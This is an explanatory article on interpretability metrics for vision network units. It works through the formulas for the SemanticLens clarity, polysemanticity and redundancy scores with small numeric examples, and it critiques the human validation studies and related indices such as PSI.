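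They also warn that an embedding model can have its own biases. If it gives too much weight to a ruler at the edge of a medical photograph, units whose examples contain rulers will look more coherent than they are.

For some specialised subjects, no suitable embedding model exists. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the network under study instead, though they expect worse results. This also risks circularity if the vectors come from the same layer as the unit, because the unit's strongest examples all have a high value in the unit's own entry, and that alone makes their vectors more similar.

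The absolute values also differ between embedding models. Two unrelated photographs may have a similarity near 0 in one model and well above 0 in another, so a clarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used. Computing the same score for randomly chosen images provides a simple baseline.

### One vector for a whole unit

Clarity and polysemanticity need the separate vectors of a unit's examples. To compare one unit with another, or to search for units by text, it is easier to have a single vector per unit. Dreyer and colleagues use the mean embedding, which is the average of the example vectors:

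ϑ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

Averaging reduces the differences between examples. Suppose each vector consists of a part shared by all the examples and an unrelated part of equal length. A single vector then has a similarity of 0.71 to the shared direction, while the mean of 30 has a similarity of 0.98. In the researchers' user study on similar units, comparing mean embeddings also matched people's ratings better than comparing the examples one by one.

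Averaging preserves anything the examples share by accident. If all 30 crops contain grass, the mean embedding will reflect grass too. Averaging also represents polysemantic units badly. If half of a unit's examples are cats and half are cars, the mean lies between the two groups. If the two groups' embeddings are orthogonal and equal in length, the mean has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, and it may be closest to the mean embedding of another cat-and-car unit. A search for "cat" would rank this unit below one that responds only to cats.

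### The SemanticLens library

Fraunhofer HHI offers this procedure as a free Python library, also called SemanticLens, for PyTorch networks. The user supplies a network, a dataset and the names of the layers to examine. The program collects the examples and embeds them with a built-in CLIP model or another model that the user adds. It stores the results, so the user can compute several scores without running the network again.

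The result is a block of numbers with one vector for every example of every unit, called a "concept database" in the SemanticLens documentation. For the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50, with 30 examples each and 768 numbers per vector from the base version of DINOv2, the block contains about 47 million numbers and takes up less than 200 megabytes. The library computes clarity and polysemanticity from this block, and redundancy from the mean embeddings, which it can also search with a phrase or a picture. People can try these functions in an online demo without installing anything.

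The default settings in the SemanticLens library do not reproduce the published method. The library has two tools for collecting examples, and its introductory example uses the simpler one, which ranks images by activation and, according to the documentation, returns them uncropped. The introductory example then embeds these images with an early OpenAI CLIP model instead of DINOv2. Its scores are therefore computed from images that still include the background that Dreyer and colleagues cropped out.

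The other tool uses CRP and collects 100 examples per unit by default. Its default image preparation function crops and masks the images, so anyone reproducing the published scores should check that the embedding model receives unmasked crops. The library also counts a unit as active if it has at least one nonzero activation, which is a looser definition than the training experiments used.

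## Computing clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

Clarity and polysemanticity are scores for a single unit, while redundancy is a score for a whole layer. Vectors with two numbers are enough to show how the formulas behave. Each can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and the similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

### Clarity

Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a unit's examples. For n examples with the vectors v₁ to vₙ,

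clarity = (sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)).

The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order, so the divisor is n(n − 1), twice the number of pairs. Three examples at 0°, 0° and 90° form one pair with a similarity of 1 and two pairs with a similarity of 0, so their clarity is 1/3. The two cats and the car from the earlier example, with similarities of 0.96, 0.28 and 0, have a clarity of 0.41.

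A set of 30 examples has 435 pairs, so a layer of 2,048 units requires about 890,000 similarities. Dreyer and colleagues avoid most of this work with an equivalent formula. First, scale every vector to length 1, giving u₁ to uₙ. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is just uᵢ · uⱼ. Multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives

‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖² = sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all i and j.

On the right, n of the terms multiply a vector by itself, and each of these equals 1. The remaining terms are the sum in the clarity formula, which must therefore equal ‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖² − n. If m is the mean of the unit-length vectors, their sum is n · m, and the expression becomes n²‖m‖² − n. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives the fast form:

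clarity = n/(n − 1) · (‖m‖² − 1/n).

For the examples at 0°, 0° and 90°, the vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (2/3, 1/3), and its squared length is 5/9. Subtracting 1/3 leaves 2/9, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 1/3, as before. A program using this formula only has to add 30 vectors per unit.

In the fast form, clarity depends on the length of the mean of the examples' arrows. The mean is long when the arrows point the same way and shorter when they point in different directions and partly cancel out. Clarity is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and −1/(n − 1), its lowest possible value, if they cancel completely. For 30 examples, that minimum is only about −0.03, so in practice the scale runs from about 0 to 1.

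Dreyer and colleagues want clarity to be low when the examples contain a lot of distracting background, or when a unit's theme is so abstract that its examples look unrelated at first glance. For instance, a unit for evenly spaced parallel lines might have fences, radiators and zebras as its examples. A person could work out the theme after a minute, but the unit would still have low clarity.

A unit can have a middling clarity score because its examples form distinct groups or because they are all loosely related. Suppose a unit's examples are 15 nearly identical cats and 15 nearly identical cars, and that cats and cars have a similarity of 0. Then 210 of the 435 pairs match, and clarity is 0.48. A second unit, whose examples are 30 loosely related pictures of dogs with a similarity of 0.48 between every pair, has the same clarity. Only the first unit is polysemantic, so a separate score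 is needed to tell them apart.

### Polysemanticity

To compute polysemanticity, a program first divides the examples into two clusters using k-means. This algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The program then adds up the vectors in each cluster to get two sums, s₁ and s₂, and computes

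polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂).

If two examples are at 0° and two are at 90°, the cluster sums are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, so the score is 1. If the examples are instead at 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°, k-means puts the first two in one cluster and the last two in the other, and the sums point to 5° and 25°. The cosine of the 20° between them is 0.94, so the score is about 0.06. K-means has split a single theme in half, but this barely raises the score because the two halves point in nearly the same direction.

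*DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, compares the centres of the two clusters instead of the sums. A centre is the sum divided by the number of examples, so it has the same direction as the sum and gives the same score. Of the methods tested on a DINOv2 model, DUNE had the highest clarity but only the second-lowest polysemanticity, so the two scores can rank methods differently.

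The SemanticLens library's documentation gives the range of polysemanticity as 0 to 1, but the formula allows values up to 2. For example, two clusters whose sums are 120° apart score 1.5. Clarity ignores the length of each example's vector, while the published formula for polysemanticity adds the vectors unscaled, so longer ones have more influence. Scaling every vector to length 1 first removes this difference.

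### One stray image

Three examples at 0° and one at 90° also have a polysemanticity of 1. Their sums, (3, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, and the cosine does not depend on how many examples are in each sum. A single outlier therefore gives the same polysemanticity as an even split. With 29 identical examples and one unrelated one, a unit has a clarity of 0.93 and a polysemanticity of 1.

In a real example set, the effect of a stray image depends on the other images. K-means searches for the division that leaves the vectors closest to their centres. Suppose a unit's examples are 29 dogs and a lamp, with a similarity of 0.7 between any two dogs and 0 between the lamp and each dog. The best division puts the lamp on its own, and the score is 1. Now suppose the dogs are of two types, 15 of one and 14 of the other, with a similarity of 0.8 within a type and 0.6 between types. The average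 similarity between dogs is still about 0.7, but the best division now separates the two types and puts the lamp with the smaller group, and the score falls to 0.26.

Anyone who finds a high polysemanticity score should therefore check the cluster sizes. This requires repeating the clustering, because the library's function returns only the score.

### Always two clusters

K-means finds as many clusters as the user specifies, and Dreyer and colleagues always use two. If a unit has three unrelated themes with ten examples each, two of the themes end up in the same cluster, and the score is 1, just as for a unit with two themes. The score measures how far apart the two clusters are, so it can't be used to count meanings.

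Polysemanticity scores are only comparable if they use the same number of clusters. With more than two clusters, polysemanticity is one minus the clarity of all the sums. If the program looks for three clusters in a unit with two unrelated themes, it has to divide one of the themes. The three sums then have pairwise similarities of 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 2/3 instead of the 1 that two clusters would give.

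In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues object to choosing the number of clusters in advance, and their method picks it automatically for each neuron. The SemanticLens library keeps two as the default but lets the user change it. It also uses the same random starting point for k-means every time, which makes the score repeatable, though another starting point might give a better division.

The formula also ignores whether a gap separates the clusters. Examples at 0°, 0°, 60° and 60° form two tight groups and score 0.5. Examples spread evenly at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° also score 0.5, because they split into two clusters whose sums point to 15° and 75°. If all 30 examples are unrelated to each other, the score is 1, the same as for a perfect cat-and-car unit. Clarity distinguishes these two cases, since it is 0 for the unrelated images and 0.48 for the cats and cars.

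Sometimes the two clusters differ in subject but share the property that the unit detects. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit in a ResNet-50 that responds to a mop-like texture. The network uses it to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. An embedding model that groups images by subject would probably separate the dogs from the mops, so the unit would get a high polysemanticity score even though one short phrase describes what it detects.

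### The gain in clarity as an alternative

Another way to detect two themes is to measure how much clarity rises when the examples are split into clusters. The program averages the clarity of the clusters and subtracts the clarity of the whole set. For two examples at 0° and two at 90°, clarity rises from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 0.67.

This measure is much less sensitive to a stray image. With 30 examples, the gain is 0.52 for an even split between two tight, unrelated themes. It is 0.07 for 29 identical examples and one stray, if the program leaves out the stray's cluster, which has no pairs. The gain is slightly larger for the two tight groups 60° apart (0.33) than for the four evenly spread examples (0.27).

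The gain's weakness is that it also depends on how similar the items within each theme are. If the cats have a similarity of only 0.4 to each other, and so do the cars, sorting them raises clarity from 0.19 to 0.40, a gain of only 0.21. Yet the themes are as unrelated as before, and one minus the cosine is still 1. Dreyer and colleagues found in their user study that the gain agreed less well with people's judgements than the measure they had proposed.

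They trace the idea to *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same institute. *PURE* divided each neuron's 100 strongest examples into two clusters, then subtracted the average straight-line distance between examples in the same cluster from the average distance between examples in different clusters. With this measure, it found a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and to boars, and another that responds to white spots, both on dark round objects and on birds' wings. Neurons with low scores included one for lines and one for the structure of coral.

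Unlike the gain, the distance version is not resistant to outliers. It averages each kind of pair separately, however few pairs there are, so an even split between 0° and 90° scores 1.41, and so does a single outlier at 90° with the rest at 0°.

### Similarity and redundancy

To compare two units, a program uses their mean embeddings, the averages of their example vectors. If these are ϑₖ and ϑⱼ, the similarity of the units is

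similarity(k, j) = cos(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ).

The units can belong to different layers or even different networks, as long as the same embedding model produced the vectors.

Redundancy applies this to a layer. For each unit, the program finds the highest similarity to any other unit, and then it averages these values over the m units of the layer:

redundancy = (1/m) · (sum over k of the largest similarity(k, j) with j ≠ k).

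Suppose a layer has three units, with mean embeddings at 0°, 0° and 90°. The first two are each other's closest match, with a similarity of 1. The third has a similarity of 0 to both, so the redundancy is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. If the layer also had a fourth unit at 90°, every unit would have an exact match, and the redundancy would be 1.

Redundancy counts only each unit's closest match, so it doesn't measure how many copies a unit has. A layer of 1,024 different pairs of identical units scores 1, and so does a layer of 2,048 copies of a single unit, although the first represents 1,024 times as many different things. Counting the units above a similarity threshold would show the difference. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs in ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained with a better procedure.

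### Why wide layers score higher

Adding a unit to a layer can never lower an existing unit's highest similarity, because all the earlier candidates for its closest match are still there. The average can still fall, because it now includes the new unit's own highest similarity. For example, two identical units have a redundancy of 1, and adding a third at a right angle to them lowers it to 2/3. But when many units respond to things from the same limited range, a wider layer will usually contain closer matches.

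The effect can be large. If each unit picks one of 1,000 themes at random, and two units have a similarity of 1 when they share a theme and 0 otherwise, then a unit in a layer of m units has a 1 − 0.999^(m − 1) chance of sharing its theme with at least one other. The expected redundancy is therefore 0.40 for the 512 units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 and 0.87 for the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50, even though the units in both layers pick their themes in the same way.

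Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in larger, wider models such as ResNet-101. They suggest that wider layers leave room for duplicates, which may make a network more robust. That may be true, but the formula would produce some of the difference even if the extra units did not make the network more robust. It would be fairer to draw 512 units at random from the wider layer, compute their redundancy, and average over many draws. In the imaginary example, this would give 0.40 for both layers.

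### Zebra stripes and fish stripes

Two units with similar examples may still serve different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish. An embedding model may give the two kinds of stripes similar vectors, which makes the units semantically redundant. But a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need both units, because each provides evidence for a different answer. In that case the units are not functionally redundant, and removing either one would make the network worse.

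A unit can also carry information that isn't reflected in its label. In their skin-lesion classifier, Dreyer and colleagues labelled 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer as detectors of irrelevant things, such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and removed them. The classifier remained highly sensitive to these things. For example, adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced its accuracy on them by more than 20%. Some of the remaining units must therefore have carried information about redness, even though their examples hadn't led to that label.

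The redundancy score measures how much the units' examples look alike. To find out whether two units can replace each other, researchers have to intervene in the network. If removing either one alone changes little but removing both does a lot of damage, each can stand in for the other.

### What random images would score

In the examples so far, unrelated images have a similarity of 0, but some embedding models give them a higher similarity. Suppose that any two unrelated images have a similarity of 0.2, and that a unit's 30 examples are chosen at random.

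The unit's clarity is then 0.2, although the examples have nothing in particular in common. If k-means divides them into two halves, the halves have a similarity of 15 × 0.2 / (1 + 14 × 0.2) = 0.79, so polysemanticity is 0.21. If unrelated images had a similarity of 0, polysemanticity would be 1. A unit without a theme can therefore have low or high polysemanticity, depending on the embedding model.

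Redundancy changes the most. Averaging 30 random images cancels out most of what distinguishes them and leaves what all photographs share. If random images have an average pairwise similarity of 0.2, the mean embeddings of two units with random examples have a similarity of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/30) = 0.88. A layer of such units would score at least about 0.88. High redundancy can mean that units duplicate each other, or that their examples are too mixed to give them distinct averages.

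In the training experiments by Dreyer and colleagues, networks trained without any special penalty had an average polysemanticity of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The averages alone don't show whether nearly every unit has two almost unrelated meanings, as a literal reading of the score implies, or whether a few stray images per unit produced these figures.

A comparison with chance requires the scores of many random sets of the same size. If these have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a unit's score x becomes

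z = (x − μ) / σ,

which is the number of standard deviations between the unit and chance. With a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a clarity of 0.30 is five standard deviations above chance, though it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1. For redundancy, each random layer needs as many sets as the real layer has units, because the score depends on the width.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a problem that random examples don't correct. Some neurons in language models respond to a particular word in all its senses, and a standard score counts them as polysemantic even though each detects only the word's form. Subtracting the expected effect of word form reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the standard score had flagged. This correction needs data labelled with the sense of each word.

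### The Polysemanticity Index

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) included a comparison with chance in their score, the Polysemanticity Index (PSI). They tested it on the last two stages of a ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4. For each channel, they used CLIP to embed the 50 image patches that activate it most, then computed three quantities.

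The first is separation. K-means divides the patches into two, three, four and five clusters, and the program keeps the division with the highest silhouette score. For one patch, this score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. It takes the gap between clusters into account, so when divided into two clusters, examples at 0°, 0°, 60° and 60° score 1, while the evenly spread set at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° scores 0.70.

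The second is how well the clusters match the images' class labels. Gupta and Kumar use normalised mutual information, which is 1 if clusters and classes correspond exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The third is how easily the clusters can be named. The program compares each cluster's average vector with 1,602 short texts and takes the difference between the best match and the second best. A large difference suggests that one name fits much better than any other.

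For each quantity, the program computes 20 values from randomised data, uses them to convert the real value into a z-score, and applies the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This turns a chance-level result (z = 0) into 0.5 and one that is two standard deviations above chance into 0.88. PSI is the product of the three resulting numbers, so a channel at chance on all of them scores 0.125.

The multiplication is less strict than the logical AND that Gupta and Kumar describe, in which a channel needs all three kinds of evidence to score highly. A channel with overwhelming evidence of two kinds and none of the third scores 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.73³ = 0.39 for a channel one standard deviation above chance on all three. The naming quantity also includes no comparison between clusters, so two clusters that both match "dog" far better than anything else would count as strong evidence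 for two meanings.

The randomisation for separation has a more serious problem. According to the paper, the program applies the same random rotation to all of a channel's vectors. As Gupta and Kumar point out, a rotation leaves every distance and angle between the vectors unchanged, so the silhouette score should also stay the same, and the z-score should be about 0 for every channel. Yet they report that separation alone perfectly distinguishes real channels from randomised ones in layer4. Either the program did something other than what the paper describes, or the result has another cause. Rotating each vector separately would have destroyed the clusters, and so would using patches from randomly chosen channels.

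The full index also distinguishes real channels from randomised ones well. When one of each is picked at random, the real channel has the higher PSI about 99% of the time in layer4 and 94% in layer3. This shows that real channels have structured examples, but not that the index separates polysemantic channels from those with a single theme. Showing that would require human judgements or other independent labels, and the researchers report none.

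Their closest substitute is an experiment on ten high-scoring channels from layer4. When they replaced the patch that most activated a channel in an image with another patch from the same cluster, the activation rose by an average of 0.15 relative to the channel's typical range. When the new patch came from the other cluster, the activation fell significantly. This suggests that the clusters differ in a way that affects how the network responds. But it is odd that the channels responded so much less to patches from the other cluster, since both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate a channel most.

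Channels in layer4 mostly had higher scores than those in layer3, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as polysemanticity increasing with depth. But layer4 responds to objects such as dog faces and car wheels, while layer3 responds more to textures. Objects match class labels and names better than textures do, and this alone could raise two of the three quantities.

The ranking of channels is also unstable, so a researcher looking for the most polysemantic channels would get a rather different list with each setting. With 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original, and with 10 patches the correlation was 0.21. Switching to another CLIP text model produced values of the naming quantity that had a correlation of about 0.21 with the old ones.

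In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar later proposed an index that infers the number of components from the data and accounts for how well separated they are. On an artificial benchmark, its rank correlation with the correct answers was 0.755. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where mathematical analysis gives an independent measure of how mixed each neuron is, the index's correlation with that measure was only 0.255.

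### Reading the scores together

Each score can have several causes, so a combination of scores is more informative than any one alone. Redundancy describes a whole layer, so the equivalent for a single unit is its highest similarity to another unit. Scores are "high" or "low" relative to those of random example sets of the same size.

| Clarity | Polysemanticity | Highest similarity to another unit | Likely meaning | What to check |
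|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | One recognisable theme that no other unit shares | Whether the examples share a subject or only a background |
| High | Low | High | One theme that several units share | Whether the network needs both units, as with the zebra and the boarfish |
| High | High | Any | One theme and a few stray images | The size of the smaller cluster |
| Middling | High | Any | Two or more themes, or one property found in different subjects | Each cluster separately, then what they have in common |
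| Middling | Low | Any | One loose or abstract theme | More examples, and tighter crops |
| Near chance | Any | High | No visible theme, and an average that resembles those of other mixed units | Whether the unit activates at all, and whether the dataset contains what it responds to |
| Near chance | High | Low | Many unrelated themes, or a theme that the embedding model misses | The examples themselves, and a second embedding model |

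## Checking the three scores against people

To test whether the scores agree with people's judgments, Dreyer and colleagues ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. There was one study each on clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity of two units. Each study had six batches of tasks, and each batch took about 15 minutes. All the units came from the penultimate layers of ResNets trained on ImageNet.

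| | Similarity | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | find the outlier among three sets | choose the clearer of two sets, and rate one set | count the themes in a set |
| Networks (batches) | ResNet50v2 (4), ResNet50 (1), ResNet34 (1) | ResNet50v2 (4), ResNet50 (1), ResNet50.a1 (1) | ResNet50v2 (2), ResNet101v2 (2), ResNet50.a1 (2) |
| Tasks per batch | 50 | 32 | 28 |
| Examples per set | 10 | 10 | 20 |
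| Accuracy needed for the $2 payment | above 41% | above 66% | above 39% |
| Bonus | $1 above 75%, $1.50 above 85% | $1 above 92% | $1 above 92% |
| Accuracy needed to stay in the data | 55% | 70% | 72% |
| Results kept | 59 of 108 | 74 of 90 | 85 of 108 |

The endings "v2" and "a1" mark versions of a network trained with different procedures.

### Finding the odd one out

For each task in the similarity study, the researchers picked two units at random and took the 20 strongest examples of each. They put every second example of the first unit into one set and dealt the second unit's examples alternately into two more, so that neither of those two had stronger examples than the other. Participants saw the three sets in a random order and picked the outlier. They also rated how confident they were and how similar the outlier was to the other two sets, both in steps of 20 percentage points.

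The researchers compared these answers with the average similarity between the outlier and the other two sets,

s = (cos(ϑ_odd, ϑ_a) + cos(ϑ_odd, ϑ_b)) / 2,

where each ϑ is the mean embedding of a set. This number correlated strongly with people's similarity ratings, their confidence and their accuracy. Using straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity made no significant difference.

People found the outlier in 85.6% of cases. A program that assumed the two sets with the most similar mean embeddings belonged together was right in over 97%.

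### Choosing the clearer set

Each task in the clarity study had three questions. In the first, participants chose the clearer of two sets, one of which was a decoy made of examples from ten different units. In the second, they rated a single set on a five-point scale from "very unclear" to "very clear". In the third, they again chose between two sets, both from real units.

The first question checked whether people were paying attention, and the results come from the other two. Clarity correlated strongly with the five-point ratings, and the difference in clarity between two sets correlated strongly with how often people chose one over the other.

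Neither of these questions has a right answer, so the study supports using the clarity score only to predict how clear a neuron seems to people. The comparison of six vision transformers showed that people can feel sure about a feature and still be wrong.

The odd-one-out task does have a right answer, but it only tests whether a participant can notice which examples belong together, and it only uses examples from the top 20 of some unit.

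### Counting themes

In the polysemanticity study, participants looked at a unit's 20 strongest examples and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. The researchers scored "one" as 0, "no common theme" as 0.5, and both "two" and "three or more" as 1. Since two themes and five themes both score 1, the study can't show whether the polysemanticity score rises with the number of themes.

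The researchers compared the average rating of each unit with their polysemanticity score, plain clarity, and the gain in clarity after clustering. The polysemanticity score generally had a significantly higher correlation with the ratings than the other two measures. It was also best at picking out the units that people rated as polysemantic.

Counting "no common theme" as 0.5 probably widened polysemanticity's lead over clarity. Imagine three units, one with a single tight theme, one with two unrelated themes and one with no theme. If everyone agrees about them, their ratings are 0, 1 and 0.5. Their polysemanticity scores might be 0, 1 and 1, and their clarity scores 0.9, 0.48 and 0. The ratings then have a correlation of 0.87 with polysemanticity and −0.47 with clarity. If "no common theme" had counted as 1, the correlations would have been 1 and −0.85. Clarity is lowest for the unit without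 a theme, so giving that unit a middling rating weakens clarity's correlation with the ratings.

The choice is defensible because a unit without a theme isn't polysemantic in the usual sense. But it affects the size of the lead, and repeating the comparison without these answers would show how much.

### What a correlation of 0.74 means

Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 in all three studies and plot each one with a 95% confidence interval. If each unit in the polysemanticity study contributed one average rating, the study had 168 data points, and the interval around a correlation of 0.74 would run from about 0.66 to 0.80.

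With a correlation of this size, the scores and the ratings still disagree about many individual units. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that they put two randomly chosen units in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 77% for r = 0.74. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the ratings, since each batch had only about 10 to 14 usable results. A noise ceiling would show how much of it does.

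A separate study, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), arrived at a similar figure by counting agreements directly. Its proposed MonoSemanticity score is related to clarity and also computed with DINOv2. The score averages the similarity over all pairs of images in a large dataset, rather than using a fixed number of top examples, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. Mechanical Turk workers saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose which set looked more alike and more focused on one thing. There were 1,000 questions, with three answers each and 71 participants in total.

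The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only 55.7%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose steadily with the difference and reached 93.5% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9. The overall 79.0% applies only if all differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common. Within a single layer, small differences are probably much more common than large ones, so agreement on two randomly chosen units would be lower.

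Both studies therefore suggest using such scores to separate very clear units from very unclear ones, or to compare averages over many units. They give little support for ranking two units whose scores are close. The workers in the second study were asked about similarity, which the score computes, so their answers are weaker evidence about understanding.

### Which embedding model agrees best with people

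Dreyer and colleagues repeated the similarity analysis with four embedding models: DINOv2, OpenAI's CLIP, the LAION version of CLIP and MobileCLIP. Agreement with people varied by model, and the researchers conclude that it is higher for newer and more capable CLIP models.

Three CLIP models are a weak basis for a general rule. In the labelling experiment described earlier, the newer LAION version did worse than OpenAI's original. A newer model may well be a good first choice, but the ranking could change with the task and the images. An embedding model that groups random pairs of units the way people do might also be worse at judging whether one unit's examples share a theme.

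### Who remained after filtering

The paper reports more than 218 participants, but 218 is also the number of results that survived the filters, out of 306. If some workers completed more than one batch, there were fewer people than results. The filters removed 45% of the results in the similarity study, 18% in the clarity study and 21% in the polysemanticity study. Losses on this scale are common in crowd work. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues could not use 43% of their responses in their main analysis.

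The similarity study lost more results because it had two filters. The first removed results with an accuracy below 55%, where guessing would give 33%. The second removed results in which the correlation between the two ratings, confidence and perceived similarity, was above 0.15. The researchers expected this correlation to be negative, because people should be less confident when the outlier looks similar to the other sets. They don't report how many results each filter removed.

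The second filter can raise the agreement between people and the score, even though it doesn't use the computed similarities. Suppose that two of ten participants read the similarity scale backwards. Their answers cancel those of two others, so the average rating varies only 60% as much as it should, while the noise stays the same. Suppose also that the score has a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings perfectly reliable people would give, and that each person's noise has twice the variance of those ratings. Removing the two participants then raises the measured correlation from 0.64 to 0.72.

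This increase is legitimate if the two really misread the scale. But the filter could also remove careful people. Someone whose confidence depends mainly on how well the matching pair fits together might show no correlation between the two ratings, and could exceed 0.15 by chance over 50 tasks. The filter is also bad at catching carelessness. If participants chose both ratings at random, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the filter would keep roughly 85% of such participants.

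The filter in the polysemanticity study is more directly connected to the scores. The researchers chose units with high clarity scores for its control questions. On average, half of these questions showed examples from one such unit, and the other half mixed examples from two. A participant who saw two themes in a single unit was therefore marked wrong, even if both themes were there. People could get 7 of the 28 control questions wrong and still stay in the data, so a few such disagreements would not have excluded anyone. But the filter does favour people who agree with the clarity score, which a validation study should avoid.

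The clarity study's control is better in this respect. Its decoy mixes examples from different units, so it should be hard for people to understand regardless of the clarity score.

### Are the scores more reliable than people?

Dreyer and colleagues conclude from the odd-one-out results that computed measures "can even be more reliable than humans". They add that Mechanical Turk workers often hurry to maximise their pay, so their results may not show how well people can do.

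The caveat about haste is serious, because doing 50 tasks in 15 minutes leaves 18 seconds per task to compare 30 image crops and answer three questions. Participants earned a base rate of $8 an hour, or $14 with the highest bonus. However, the 85.6% accuracy already excludes the least accurate results. If all 49 removed results were no better than guessing, accuracy before filtering would have been about 62%. A test with a few dozen patient, well-paid participants could show how much of the gap to 97% is due to haste.

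Even if the gap remained, it would only show that the program is better at recognising which examples came from the same unit, but a score for human interpretability has to predict what people find easy. In at least 11% of the answers, the program was right and the person was wrong. In those cases, the embedding model separated two units that the person did not, so its similarities could make units look more distinct than they are to people.

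The researchers' follow-up supports this distinction. People's confidence and similarity ratings were better than the computed similarity s at identifying hard tasks, meaning those in which fewer than 65% of answers were correct.

Their explanation is that s measures only how similar the outlier is to the other two sets, but people may also struggle when those two sets don't look much alike. For example, s may be 0.6 in two tasks, while the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 in one and 0.65 in the other. The second task should be much harder. Subtracting s from the matching pair's similarity gives margins of 0.3 and 0.05, which might predict difficulty better than s alone.

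### Redundancy and near-duplicates

No one rated redundancy. The similarity study tested one part of the score, the similarity between two units, but redundancy uses only each unit's closest match. In a layer of 2,048 units, a randomly chosen partner has a 1 in 2,047 chance of being a given unit's closest match, so the study's 300 random pairs probably included no closest matches.

The correlation in the similarity study therefore mostly reflects whether people and the embedding model can tell fairly different units apart. They could agree on those units and still disagree about whether two units that respond to dogs' ears are duplicates. To test redundancy, researchers could show people each unit next to its closest match and ask whether both should have the same name.

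### Other layers and other kinds of data

The penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier is a favourable place to test these scores because many of its units respond to objects or parts of objects, which DINOv2 and CLIP represent well. Units in early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and these models might not capture the differences that matter there.

An earlier score shows that validity can depend on the layer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each unit by the average pairwise similarity of the five images that activated it most strongly. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares an image network's responses to two pictures at several layers. To check it against people, they used the answers Zimmermann and colleagues had collected in the two-choice matching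 test. A program picked the query image closest to any of the strongly activating references, and the researchers measured how well this predicted people's choices.

For early layers of a ResNet-50, the AUC was up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. It was lower for later layers, so Klindt and colleagues restricted most of their remaining analysis to an early layer. LPIPS is sensitive to local structure, and DINOv2 may well have the opposite weakness. The Machine Interpretability Score develops the same idea of comparing query images with references.

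The SemanticLens studies also did not include vision transformers or VGG networks, though the researchers later scored both. The studies therefore did not test scores based on the cruder crops that transformers required. Participants probably saw crops with darkened backgrounds, like those in the paper, while the embedding model received crops without the darkening.

Results from images may not carry over to text. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a high correlation between human ratings and an automatic polysemanticity score for language-model features. However, the annotator labelled each cluster the program had found before rating the feature on an 11-point scale, and seeing the text already sorted may have influenced the rating.

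Agreement was lower in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), which tested written descriptions of what a model's training rewards. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers and a language model used the descriptions to score a model's responses. Over 400 judgements, the correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.497. The task is quite different from rating neurons, but the lower correlation suggests that 0.74 is not typical of automated judgements of interpretability.

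### A checklist for validating a score

Checking a score on a new network can be inexpensive. Even if every participant in the three SemanticLens studies had earned the full bonus, payments would have totaled 972 dollars before Amazon's fees. The following steps would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Choose a human task that matches the purpose of the score. Ratings are enough if the goal is to find example sets that look coherent. If people are supposed to predict when a unit activates, they should have to make predictions in the test.
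2. Sample units from every layer and type of network in which the score will be used. Cover the whole range of scores, and include pairs that score nearly the same. To validate redundancy, include each sampled unit's closest match.
3. Give people the same crops that the embedding model receives.
4. Recruit people who know the subject. Most people can recognise a dog's ear, but it takes a dermatologist to judge whether several skin lesions share a diagnostic feature.
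5. Choose control questions without using the score, for example by mixing examples from units that experts have labelled.
6. Decide which results to exclude before collecting any, and report the correlations with and without the exclusions.
7. Collect enough data. With about 100 units, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.7 is roughly 0.1 wide on either side.
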